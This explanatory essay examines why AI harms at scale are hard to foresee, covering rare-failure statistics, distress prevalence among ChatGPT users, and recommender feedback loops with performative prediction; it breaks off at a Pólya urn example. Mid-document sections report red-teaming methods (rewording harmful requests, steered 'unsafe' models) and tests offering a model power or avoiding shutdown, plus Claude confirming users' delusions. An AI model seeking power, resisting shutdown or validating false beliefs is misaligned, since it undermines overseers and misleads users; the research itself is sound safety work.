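# Why Scale Makes AI Harms Hard to Foresee: Feedback Loops, Reach and Unintended Consequences

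## Scale, reach and unanticipated effects: what the terms mean

When hundreds of millions of people use a product, it can affect society in ways that no single use reveals, just as inspecting one car can't reveal a traffic jam. In AI, this applies mainly to recommender systems, which choose and order the items in a feed, and to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which write answers to what people type. Their makers test recommendations and answers before release, but some effects appear only when many people use the systems.

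A small change to an AI model can have large effects when many people use it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's standard model, with GPT-5, which had a more clipped tone. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, and an examiner comparing old and new answers side by side would have found little to object to. But 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the change reached them in one day. Some had come to treat the old model as company, and one wrote on Reddit of losing their only friend overnight. If only one user in a thousand minded that much (an invented fraction), that would still be 700,000 people. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. A month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview covered by Fortune (2025) that he lost sleep over "very small decisions"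 about a model's behaviour, because each probably affected hundreds of millions of people.

People often use the word "scale" for several different things. Here *scale* means how much people use a system, measured by the number of users, outputs and decisions. *Reach* means how much of a population, a market or an information supply one system affects. A system can have a large reach at a small scale, or the reverse. A program that screens applicants for every hospital in a small country makes few decisions, but it affects every nurse who looks for work there. A spelling checker with a hundred million users may still affect only a small fraction of what people write.

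A *system-level effect* is an effect on a whole population, market or information supply that nobody could detect by examining any single output. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023), a review of how people and recommenders shape each other, gives an example from navigation apps. Using a traffic simulator, Cornacchia and colleagues found that such apps may lengthen journeys and raise carbon dioxide emissions once the share of drivers who follow them crosses a threshold. The harm comes from the combined effect of directions that are each sensible for the driver who receives them. The threshold depends on the simulation's assumptions.

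*AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) draws on the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha to compare AI harms to pollution. One release of waste from a refinery may do almost no harm, but the accumulated releases do a great deal, and a person with asthma can seldom trace the illness to the refinery. Large scale makes such system-level effects more likely, but it isn't required. The paper cautions that a fairly small system can also harm a society if it connects with advertisers or the media, or is part of a public service.

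ChatGPT's user numbers have grown well past those of 2025. In July, OpenAI announced that it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). In early December the Chinese technology site DoNews, citing Bloomberg, put ChatGPT above 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February. It put the number of paying users above 100 million (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). Comparisons with earlier products need care. BNN Bloomberg gives Facebook six years to its first billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives it eight and a half, counting from launch day. The shorter figure fits only a count from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. The largest feeds still have more users than any chatbot. Meta put Instagram at three billion monthly users in September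 2025, though a monthly count always runs higher than a weekly one.

### Unintended and unanticipated

The phrase "unintended consequences", common in writing about technology, covers two different situations. An *unintended consequence* is a result the designer did not aim at, whether or not the designer foresaw it. An *unanticipated consequence* is a result the designer did not foresee, whether good or bad. Every unanticipated consequence is also unintended, since nobody can aim at what they do not foresee, but some unintended consequences are foreseen. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend the nausea, but expects it in some patients and judges the treatment worthwhile. Similarly, a manager who sets numerical targets has usually read that some staff will pursue them even when doing so makes their work worse.

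How to respond to a harm depends on whether anyone foresaw it. If nobody did, the remedy is to find out more, earlier. If somebody did and went ahead, better forecasting would have changed nothing, and the question is who made that trade-off and who was harmed by it. *Unintended by Design*, a paper on the political uses of the phrase "unintended consequences", argues that the phrase serves to dismiss ethical and political concerns about technology. That criticism holds where there is evidence that the designers knew, but it cannot be assumed to hold everywhere, and such evidence is hard to find.

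The American sociologist Robert K. Merton saw this difficulty in 1936, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, still the standard account. Merton noted that people restate their purposes after the event, like the rider who is thrown from a horse and says he was simply dismounting. A company in trouble is tempted to do the opposite and present a deliberate act as an accident. Merton's main question was why deliberate action has unforeseen results, and he found five causes.

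The most obvious cause of unanticipated effects is ignorance, which Merton did not attribute only to carelessness. Some acts can lead to a range of outcomes, some outcomes depend on too many small circumstances for anyone to work out, and finding out takes time and effort that people reasonably spend elsewhere. People also make errors in judging the situation, choosing what to do or doing it, very often out of habit, when they assume that what worked before will work again. A third cause is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the immediate result so much that they do not consider any other. Basic values can have the same effect, because a person who feels bound to act in a certain way does not ask what will follow. Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, is Protestant asceticism, which led to hard work and thrift and so to wealth that eroded the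 asceticism.

The fifth cause is that a public prediction becomes a new fact in the situation it describes, which can make the prediction false. Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer; socialists spread the prediction, workers organised, and the process slowed. Predictions about people can have this effect, unlike an astronomer's prediction of a comet's path. Users of a feed likewise respond to a system that predicts what they will click. The modern name for such cases is *performative prediction*.

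Some of these causes excuse people more than others. Ignorance is a good defence when no available study would have revealed the result, but a weaker one when interest or conviction kept people from looking, since they might easily have found out. A firm that rushes a release because a rival is about to publish can truthfully say it foresaw no harm, but it might have foreseen the harm with an afternoon's thought.

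### More, or different

In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, McKenna and Hartzog (2026) start from the complaint that lawyers and judges say "scale" when they mean only "a lot". They distinguish cases where "scale is more" from cases where "scale is different".

Scale can mean simply that the same kind of effect grows with the amount of an activity. In the simplest case, if each use does harm *x*, then *n* uses do harm *nx*, but the relation can be more complicated. At some point the total may call for a different legal response, even though the kind of harm is the same. Under the American negligence test known as the Hand formula, for instance, a party is negligent if the probability of a harm times its size exceeds the burden of preventing it (*P* × *L* > *B*), and a larger activity can change the result.

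When scale is different, effects appear that did not exist at lower levels. McKenna and Hartzog's example is herd immunity. Suppose that each case of a disease would infect four others in a population without immunity, and that the vaccine always works. If a share *v* of people is vaccinated, each case infects 4(1 − *v*) others. At 74 per cent that is 1.04, and an outbreak grows; at 76 per cent it is 0.96, and the outbreak dies out. McKenna and Hartzog write that herd immunity does not arrive in increments. This is true of whether an outbreak grows or dies out, but a little too strong otherwise, since each vaccination below the threshold also slows the disease. The example therefore shows that a quantity can rise smoothly and still produce a change of kind, and an observer at 50 per cent sees no sign of where that change will come.

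A closer parallel to AI is hiring, an example McKenna and Hartzog take from the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. An employer who rejects people for an irrelevant reason, such as the layout of a CV, does each of them little lasting damage, because the next employer will have some other quirk. But if every employer uses the same screening program, one quirk shuts the same people out everywhere. The total number of rejections may be no higher, but they now fall repeatedly on the same people. The cause is reach, in the sense given above, more than scale.

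McKenna and Hartzog list four ways in which scale can be different. It can change who bears the effects, as when data about some people supports inferences about others who never supplied any. It can create new problems, like the one in hiring. It can upset an assumption about how serious a harm is, as when a manipulative button on a website looks trivial for one user but serious across all of them. And it can make remedies useless, as with private lawsuits over individual pieces of automated misinformation. The last two examples fit the list poorly. The button seems to be a case of more harm rather than a different kind, and the useless lawsuits are a change in the response to an activity, which by McKenna and Hartzog's own definition is not a change in its effects. They acknowledge that the four ways overlap.

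The distinction is still useful despite this objection, because it determines what evidence is needed. If scale only adds more of the same harm, a good estimate of the harm per use and a count of uses are enough. But if scale produces a different kind of effect, examining individual outputs won't reveal it, however many are examined or how carefully. A different effect isn't necessarily worse. McKenna and Hartzog point out that once a practice becomes normal, people and institutions may adapt to it, and the harm in each case may shrink.

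### How the products work, and how companies test them

A recommender system goes through the same steps each time someone opens a feed.

1. It retrieves some hundreds or thousands of candidates from a stock of millions, by cheap rules such as "posts from accounts this person follows" or "videos that people with similar histories watched".
2. It scores each candidate. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this person is to click, share or keep watching, and the system adds the estimates with weights that the company has chosen, for example *w*₁ × P(click) + *w*₂ × P(share) + *w*₃ × expected minutes.
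3. It ranks the candidates by score, usually with some further rules, against ten items in a row from one account, say.
4. It records what the person does, including what they skip.
5. The company retrains the model on these records, and the next feed comes from the new model.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes the cycle as running from behaviour to data, to algorithm, to exposure and back to behaviour. The measured behaviour is called *engagement*. It stands in for what people want or value, but Lerman argues it is an imperfect substitute because quick reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements. Outside researchers can describe the cycle better than they can measure it. Pedreschi and colleagues note that these researchers do not know how often platforms retrain their algorithms.

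A chatbot, by contrast, starts as a model trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so its developers then train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, people or other models compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the developers turn these preferences into a *reward signal*, a score for any answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Finally, the company puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of each conversation.

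A reward used in training can affect more of a model's behaviour than its developers intended. ChatGPT used to offer an optional "Nerdy" personality, and one reward signal in its training happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures, as Gizmodo reported. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality wrote 2.5 per cent of responses but supplied 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, or nearly eighty times as many mentions per answer as other modes. Some of the mentions in other modes were no doubt in answers to people who had asked about goblins, but OpenAI also found that the habit had spread. It explained that later training can reinforce a rewarded tic when developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company retired the personality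 in March 2026, and that it also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and mentions rose again. The goblins hurt nobody, but a harmful habit could spread in the same way.

Companies usually first test a new version offline. Engineers run it on stored material, such as a fixed set of questions with known answers or last month's feeds with the clicks hidden, and compare its scores with those of the old version. Specialists then try it by hand and look for dangerous or foolish outputs. Many products also go through an *A/B test*, in which the company randomly assigns some users to version A and others to version B and compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version. Pedreschi and colleagues describe one such experiment at Twitter,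 by Huszár and colleagues, in which one group saw posts in reverse order of time and another saw the personalised feed. Personalisation amplified political messages, those of mainstream right-wing parties more than those of the left. The inference is valid only if what happens to one group does not affect the other, but on a social network it easily can.

Outputs that pass such tests can still have untested effects through five mechanisms. A failure too rare to turn up in a trial happens many times a day when a billion people use the product. What a system shows or writes changes its users' behaviour, and its makers then train it on that behaviour. People who publish adapt their work to rank well, which changes what there is to read. People read text that AI has written, and developers train later models on it. When many people or institutions rely on one system, its mistakes affect all of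 them at once.

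## Rare failures multiplied by many users

The simplest way scale does harm is by multiplying rare failures. If a model gives a bad answer with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and people use it *n* times, the expected number of bad answers is *n* × *p*. A fault that occurs once in a million answers will occur about a thousand times in a billion, even though the model is no worse than it was in a small trial.

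If each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* uses go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million fault and a million uses a day, this chance is 63 per cent. The expected number of failures per day is still exactly one, because days with several failures offset days with none. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two quantities as equal in this case, but they nearly agree only when *np* is far below one.

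Only the second formula assumes that uses are independent. If a faulty update causes thousands of wrong answers at once, the long-run average may be the same, but the failures come in bursts. A trial without failures is then less reassuring than the formula suggests, because it may have fallen between bursts.

### What a clean test can rule out

Testers often see no failures at all. To estimate how high *p* could still be, we can find the value at which *n* tests would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, this gives *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from zero to 3/*n*. If 1,500 people take a new painkiller and none has a certain side effect, the true rate could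 still be as high as one in 500. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 test conversations, each with one question and one answer, and finds nothing wrong. The failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean up to 300,000 failures in a billion messages. Even after a million clean tests, there could still be up to 3,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that a billion messages would produce no more than one failure on average, the company would need three billion clean tests.

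The 300,000 is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. The drug-safety review warns that using the limit as an estimate can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. But the limit is higher for a subgroup than for the whole sample. If only 200 of the 10,000 test conversations imitate teenagers, the rate among teenagers could be as high as 3 in 200, or 1.5 per cent.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. These questions also apply to chatbots. If the person or program that grades the answers misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Testing ten thousand single answers reveals little about a month-long conversation. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is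 hard to arrange.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a question that it usually handles well may draw a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation to predict failures before anyone has seen them. They measure the *elicitation probability*, the probability that a particular query produces a particular behaviour. Developers can learn more from this probability than from checking one answer to each query and counting the failures, because it distinguishes a query that is practically harmless from one that nearly caused a failure.

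A few queries often account for most of the risk. Imagine 10,000 queries, of which 9,999 have an elicitation probability of one in a billion and the last has one in a hundred. That last query contributes 99.9 per cent of the expected failures, and a test that happens to leave it out will make the model look almost perfectly safe. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the top of the distribution. They ask what elicitation probability only one query in *n* exceeds, which is roughly the worst that a developer should expect among *n* queries. A test with 1,000 queries can measure this for *n* = 100 or *n* = 1,000, and the method extends it to larger numbers:

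1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line through the ten points. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, gives reasons to expect a line here.
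4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score there back to a probability.

If the probabilities are written as powers of ten, the line means that each tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by the same number. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴ (invented figures). The exponent has been divided by 1.5, from −6 to −4. For 10,000 queries it should then be about −2.67, or one in 460, and for 100,000 about −1.78, or one in 60. A behaviour that hardly ever appeared in the test would appear quite regularly in response to the worst query after release.

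Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, tried the method on the company's Claude models. Some of the queries were requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. Others gave the model a choice in which one option would increase its power or keep it from being switched off. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the share was 72 per cent. The method underestimated the true value, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34 per cent of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so more than twice as often.

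A factor of ten is still a wide margin for a release decision, since a forecast of one in 1,000 is compatible with one in 100 or one in 10,000. The forecasts also extend a line fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can change its slope. In most of the misuse experiments, the researchers measured the probability of a single fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. They also found that the overall chance of a failure can be high even when no single query is especially risky, so the riskiest queries don't always account for all of the risk. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but a popular chatbot receives billions a day, and nobody has checked whether the forecasts hold at that scale. The researchers also didn't study what happens when people begin to ask different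 things after release, or adapt their questions to get around the model's refusals.

Angell and colleagues examine how much effort it takes to measure elicitation probabilities properly. They first showed why one answer per question is too few. They gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models, without trying to get around the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable response, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

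Ten thousand answers per question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activity while it wrote, collected answers from that version, and then corrected for the difference. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to the ratio

probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe version.

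A harmful answer that the unsafe version is a thousand times more likely to give than the real model therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average score across all answers, counting harmless ones as zero, estimates the real model's failure rate. These estimates matched brute-force estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 answers were enough to measure rates of around one in 10,000.

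Using a more efficient measurement, they also tested how much the wording of a question matters and found that it matters a great deal. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from below one in a million to 19 per cent under the worst rewording. Testing one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will answer when people ask the same question in thousands of ways.

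Angell and colleagues also show that estimates from 30 per cent of the reworded requests predict the worst case in the other 70 per cent. The result is encouraging but somewhat optimistic, because they split the requests at random and different wordings of the same request could end up in both groups. The method also needs access to a model's internal workings and relies on another model to judge harm, and they have so far tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying.

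### Counting users in distress

Companies can also look for rare events in real use. A behaviour's *prevalence* is the share of users, conversations or outputs in which it occurs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the prevalence of three kinds of distress or dependence. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, a number that Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive. The last column shows each prevalence estimate multiplied by that number.

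| What the user's messages indicate | Share of weekly users | Users per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several kinds of sign, so adding them up would count some people more than once. The percentages also depend on whether users or messages are counted. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01 per cent of messages, a seventh of the share of users who showed them.

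If the same percentages held for the 1.2 billion weekly users that DoNews reported in December 2026, the first two rows would be 840,000 and 1.8 million. But the percentages are more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable. The user count may also overstate the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that, according to OpenAI, someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

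Detection is another source of error. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false alarms among 800 million users, which is large compared with the 560,000 in the table. The detector must also miss some people who are in distress, and OpenAI's post does not give the size of either error. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, cautioning more generally that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. The main message of OpenAI's post was an improvement, a fall of 65 to 80 per cent in responses that did not fully meet its standards.

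Even perfect figures of this kind would measure distress among users, not harm caused by the product. People had psychotic episodes and planned suicide long before chatbots existed, and any service with 800 million users will include many such people. Some may turn to ChatGPT because they are already unwell, and it may help some of them. The figures can't show how many of these people ChatGPT made worse, if any.

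To find the harm, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have been in distress without ChatGPT. If the rate among similar non-users were 0.06 per cent, for example, the excess would be 0.01 percentage points, or 80,000 people a week. If it were 0.08 per cent, users would be doing slightly better than non-users. This comparison could mislead, because people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't in unrecorded ways. Randomly assigning users in an A/B test would solve that problem if the company followed both groups' health for some months, but the company could hardly justify giving anyone a version it believed to be dangerous.

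OpenAI's post also doesn't establish how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automatic graders found that the updated model met its standards 91 per cent of the time. We can't apply the remaining 9 per cent to 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty. The clinicians it consulted also agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so *p* has no exact value to estimate.

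Medical records provide a separate but weak check. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the records of a large American medical provider for cases in which talking to a chatbot had apparently worsened a patient's psychosis. It estimates the prevalence at 0.013 per cent among patients diagnosed with psychosis and describes this as converging with OpenAI's figures. The agreement means little because the figures count different events in different populations, diagnosed patients in one case and all users of a chatbot in the other. The study's more useful finding is that such cases were most common among people in their first psychotic episode. The study covers a single provider, relies on what clinicians wrote down, and cannot establish causation.

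OpenAI has since published figures on teenagers, which measure time spent on ChatGPT rather than distress. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reported that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2 per cent of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch. Despite the low average, any harm from heavy use would fall mostly on that small group, which could number almost 20,000 in every million teenage users.

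### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what a chatbot does, because it rates Claude's answers as well as the users' messages. The study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of "disempowerment", defined as a person coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. It mostly measured the potential for each, since a transcript seldom shows what someone values or does afterwards.

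One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a mild case involving false beliefs, Claude lets a small factual error stand. In a moderate case it might endorse a questionable belief, and in a severe one it confirms a delusion or supplies invented information. The ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a "moderate" rating and a "severe" one as agreeing.

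Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe types were rarer, though each still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 typical conversations would have a 47 per cent chance of including no severe case of the first type. At 100 million conversations a day, a round number Sharma and colleagues chose for illustration, the same rate gives 76,000 cases daily. They caution that rates probably differ a good deal between companies' products, so the figure isn't an estimate for ChatGPT or for chatbots in general.

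Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real, including users acting on false beliefs (0.048 per cent of conversations) and users regretting messages they had sent that Claude had written (0.018 per cent). They think these figures are probably lower limits, because people who come to regret something may never return to the chat. That is plausible, but false alarms inflate the figures, and they matter most when the events being detected are this rare.

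The averages hide large differences between subjects. Moderate or severe potential of some type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use. If people brought more personal problems to Claude, the number of cases would rise even if the model did not change. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A change in the mix of subjects explains only part of the rise, because the share also grew within the riskiest subjects. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise was due to new models, to different users or to a change in who leaves ratings.

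In the same sample, users gave a thumbs-up to the conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. A company that waits for complaints will therefore miss many of these cases, and one that trains on such ratings may encourage them.

### What multiplication leaves out

Having more users makes a known failure happen more often, but does not by itself create a new kind of failure. In McKenna and Hartzog's terms, this is "scale is more", so the total harm is in principle predictable before release. If a company knows that one answer in a million will be dangerous and releases the model to a billion people, it can expect thousands of dangerous answers even though it does not intend them.

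The formula also needs a unit large enough to show the failure, and a single message is often too small. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on the mental health risks of chatbots, describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Others sleep badly or withdraw from other people, even though no single message is overtly unsafe. A test that graded messages one at a time would put *p* at zero for these users, so the formula would predict no failures among them, however many there were. Counting months of use per person would let the formula include these cases, but only if someone had already noticed the pattern and defined it as a failure.

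## How a recommender and its users retrain each other

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses assumes that the rate stays the same. In a recommender system the rate may change, because the company trains tomorrow's model on what people did with today's feed. This is a *feedback loop*: the system's outputs change the behaviour or data that later determine its outputs. Every recommender that learns from its users has such a loop, but the loop doesn't always amplify anything.

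### Once round the loop

Suppose a woman with no known interest in chess gets a chess video in her feed and watches it to the end.

Her exposure to the video matters only if she would not have found it anyway. On a site where people search for what they want, ranking may change little of what they see. On a short-video app, users choose much less of what they see. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a large Chinese app where each video starts playing before the user has chosen anything. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. She can reject any video she is shown but can't pick one that the system has left out.

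For the loop to amplify her interest, being shown more chess videos must also make her watch more of them. This could happen because she watches whatever comes up, or because she comes to like chess more as she watches. If ten chess videos in a row bore her, she will watch fewer, which damps the loop.

The app then logs only what she did with the videos it showed her. Luo and colleagues call such data "self-censoring" because a system that underestimates someone's interest in a subject rarely recommends it, and so collects little evidence that the estimate is wrong. Without correction, the system tends to keep favoring the subjects it showed early on. Engineers can partly correct for this if they also log how likely each video was to appear, and give more weight to reactions to the unlikely ones.

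At the next retraining, one chess video among 120 others often won't change the model's estimate of her tastes enough to affect the ranking. In the theoretical model that Luo and colleagues use, updating carries a penalty, so the platform responds only when the evidence passes a threshold. Such a loop can stay inactive for months until something unusual triggers it.

Finally, a higher estimate for chess has to put more chess in her feed. If the system always shows the highest-scoring videos, a tiny rise in a video's score can be enough to get it shown. If the system chooses partly at random, the same rise only slightly improves the video's chances. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (2021), by Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues at Facebook, reports simulations in which users' initial preferences grew faster when the ranking was less random.

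Suppose these steps together turn one extra chess video today into *g* extra videos tomorrow, *g*² the day after, and so on. If *g* is between zero and one, the effect dies out, and the total, including the first video, is 1/(1 − *g*). That is two videos when *g* = 0.5 and ten when *g* = 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it, such as the number of hours in a day.

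The gain *g* can also be negative, which means the system's output makes the outcome it predicts less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that flags patients who are likely to be readmitted. Staff follow up the flagged patients, who then stay well. A model retrained on those records could rate such patients as low risk, and the follow-up might stop. The paper contrasts this with a model that predicts death. Doctors who trust its forecast may withdraw treatment, and the patient dies as predicted.

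### The mathematics of performative prediction

The standard theory of machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source, whatever the model does. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *z* for a data point, such as a viewer, a video and whether the viewer watched it. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts *z*. Their main addition is the *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that arises once people are living with model θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

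PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ).

Since θ appears twice, the choice of θ can reduce risk either by improving the fit to the data or by changing the data. Perdomo and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of good model. A *performatively stable* model is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. The two coincide in ordinary machine learning but can differ here.

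Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which we can adapt to a feed with equal numbers of football and cooking videos. Without the model's influence, a viewer watches 60 per cent of the football videos offered and 40 per cent of the cooking videos. The model predicts a rate of 50 per cent plus θ for football and 50 per cent minus θ for cooking. Its predictions affect what the viewer watches, perhaps because the app displays videos with higher predicted rates more prominently. Each percentage point added to θ raises the true rate for football by 0.3 points and lowers the rate for cooking by the same amount.

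If the company starts with θ = 0, it observes a gap of 10 points on either side of 50 and retrains to θ = 10. This raises the gap to 13, the next retraining raises it to 13.9, and the process settles at 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14.3. The stable model predicts 64.3 per cent for football, which is the share the viewer now watches. All the company's data fit the model, although the model has moved the viewer's habits by more than four points.

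The optimal model sets θ higher, at 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25. It predicts that the viewer will watch 75 per cent of the football videos, when the true figure is 67.5. Even so, its average squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.225 against 0.230) because it has made the viewer more predictable. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this way of reducing error *steering*, as opposed to *learning*. Simple retraining doesn't optimise for steering, since each round takes the latest data as given, but a company that tested many models and kept the one with the lowest error after release could steer its users unintentionally.

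Retraining settled in this example because each round moved the model only 0.3 times as far as the round before. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a general condition for this, which involves three quantities:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models differ by a distance *d*, their data distributions differ by at most ε*d*. The distance between distributions here is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one heap of probability into the other.
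- β, the *smoothness*, limits how much a change in a data point can alter the slope of the loss, which is what tells training which way to adjust the parameters.
- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. A high γ means a steep-sided bowl, in which the data pin the best model down firmly.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof. In outline, if the model changes by a distance *d*, the data move by at most ε*d*, which alters the average slope of the loss by at most βε*d*. Since the bowl has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most (εβ/γ)*d*. When that ratio is below one, each retraining changes the model less than the last. After *k* rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so a ratio of 0.5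 reduces it to less than a thousandth in ten rounds.

The condition is hard to apply to a real feed. Nobody can measure ε on a commercial platform without experimenting on its users, and the loss of a large neural network isn't strongly convex. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three assumptions fails. Retraining may still settle in that case, but the result need not be good for anyone even when it does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that a company sees at a stable point give it no reason to change the model.

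In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) recall a simple case in which retraining never settles. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. A company that retrains only on the newest data will alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever. Real systems produce similar jumps wherever someone acts on a cutoff, as when a school gives extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set level.

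Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by using a random mixture of the models from successive rounds instead of seeking a single stable model. They prove that this mixture becomes stable, however people respond to predictions, provided the training method has vanishing regret, meaning that its average loss comes to match that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the newest, has vanishing regret here and yields the predictions 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, with ever smaller swings around one half. This helps explain why ordinary training methods often don't cause runaway feedback. But the mixture is stable only in the sense that no other model would have fitted the resulting data better.

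The basic theory also assumes, through D(θ), that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what happened earlier. But for a new video on a popular app, what happened earlier can matter more than anything else.

### A known rule with an unknown result

In a simple model, two equally good videos, A and B, start with one click each. A recommender shows each visitor one of them, choosing A with probability equal to A's share of all clicks so far, and every visitor clicks on what they see. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn.

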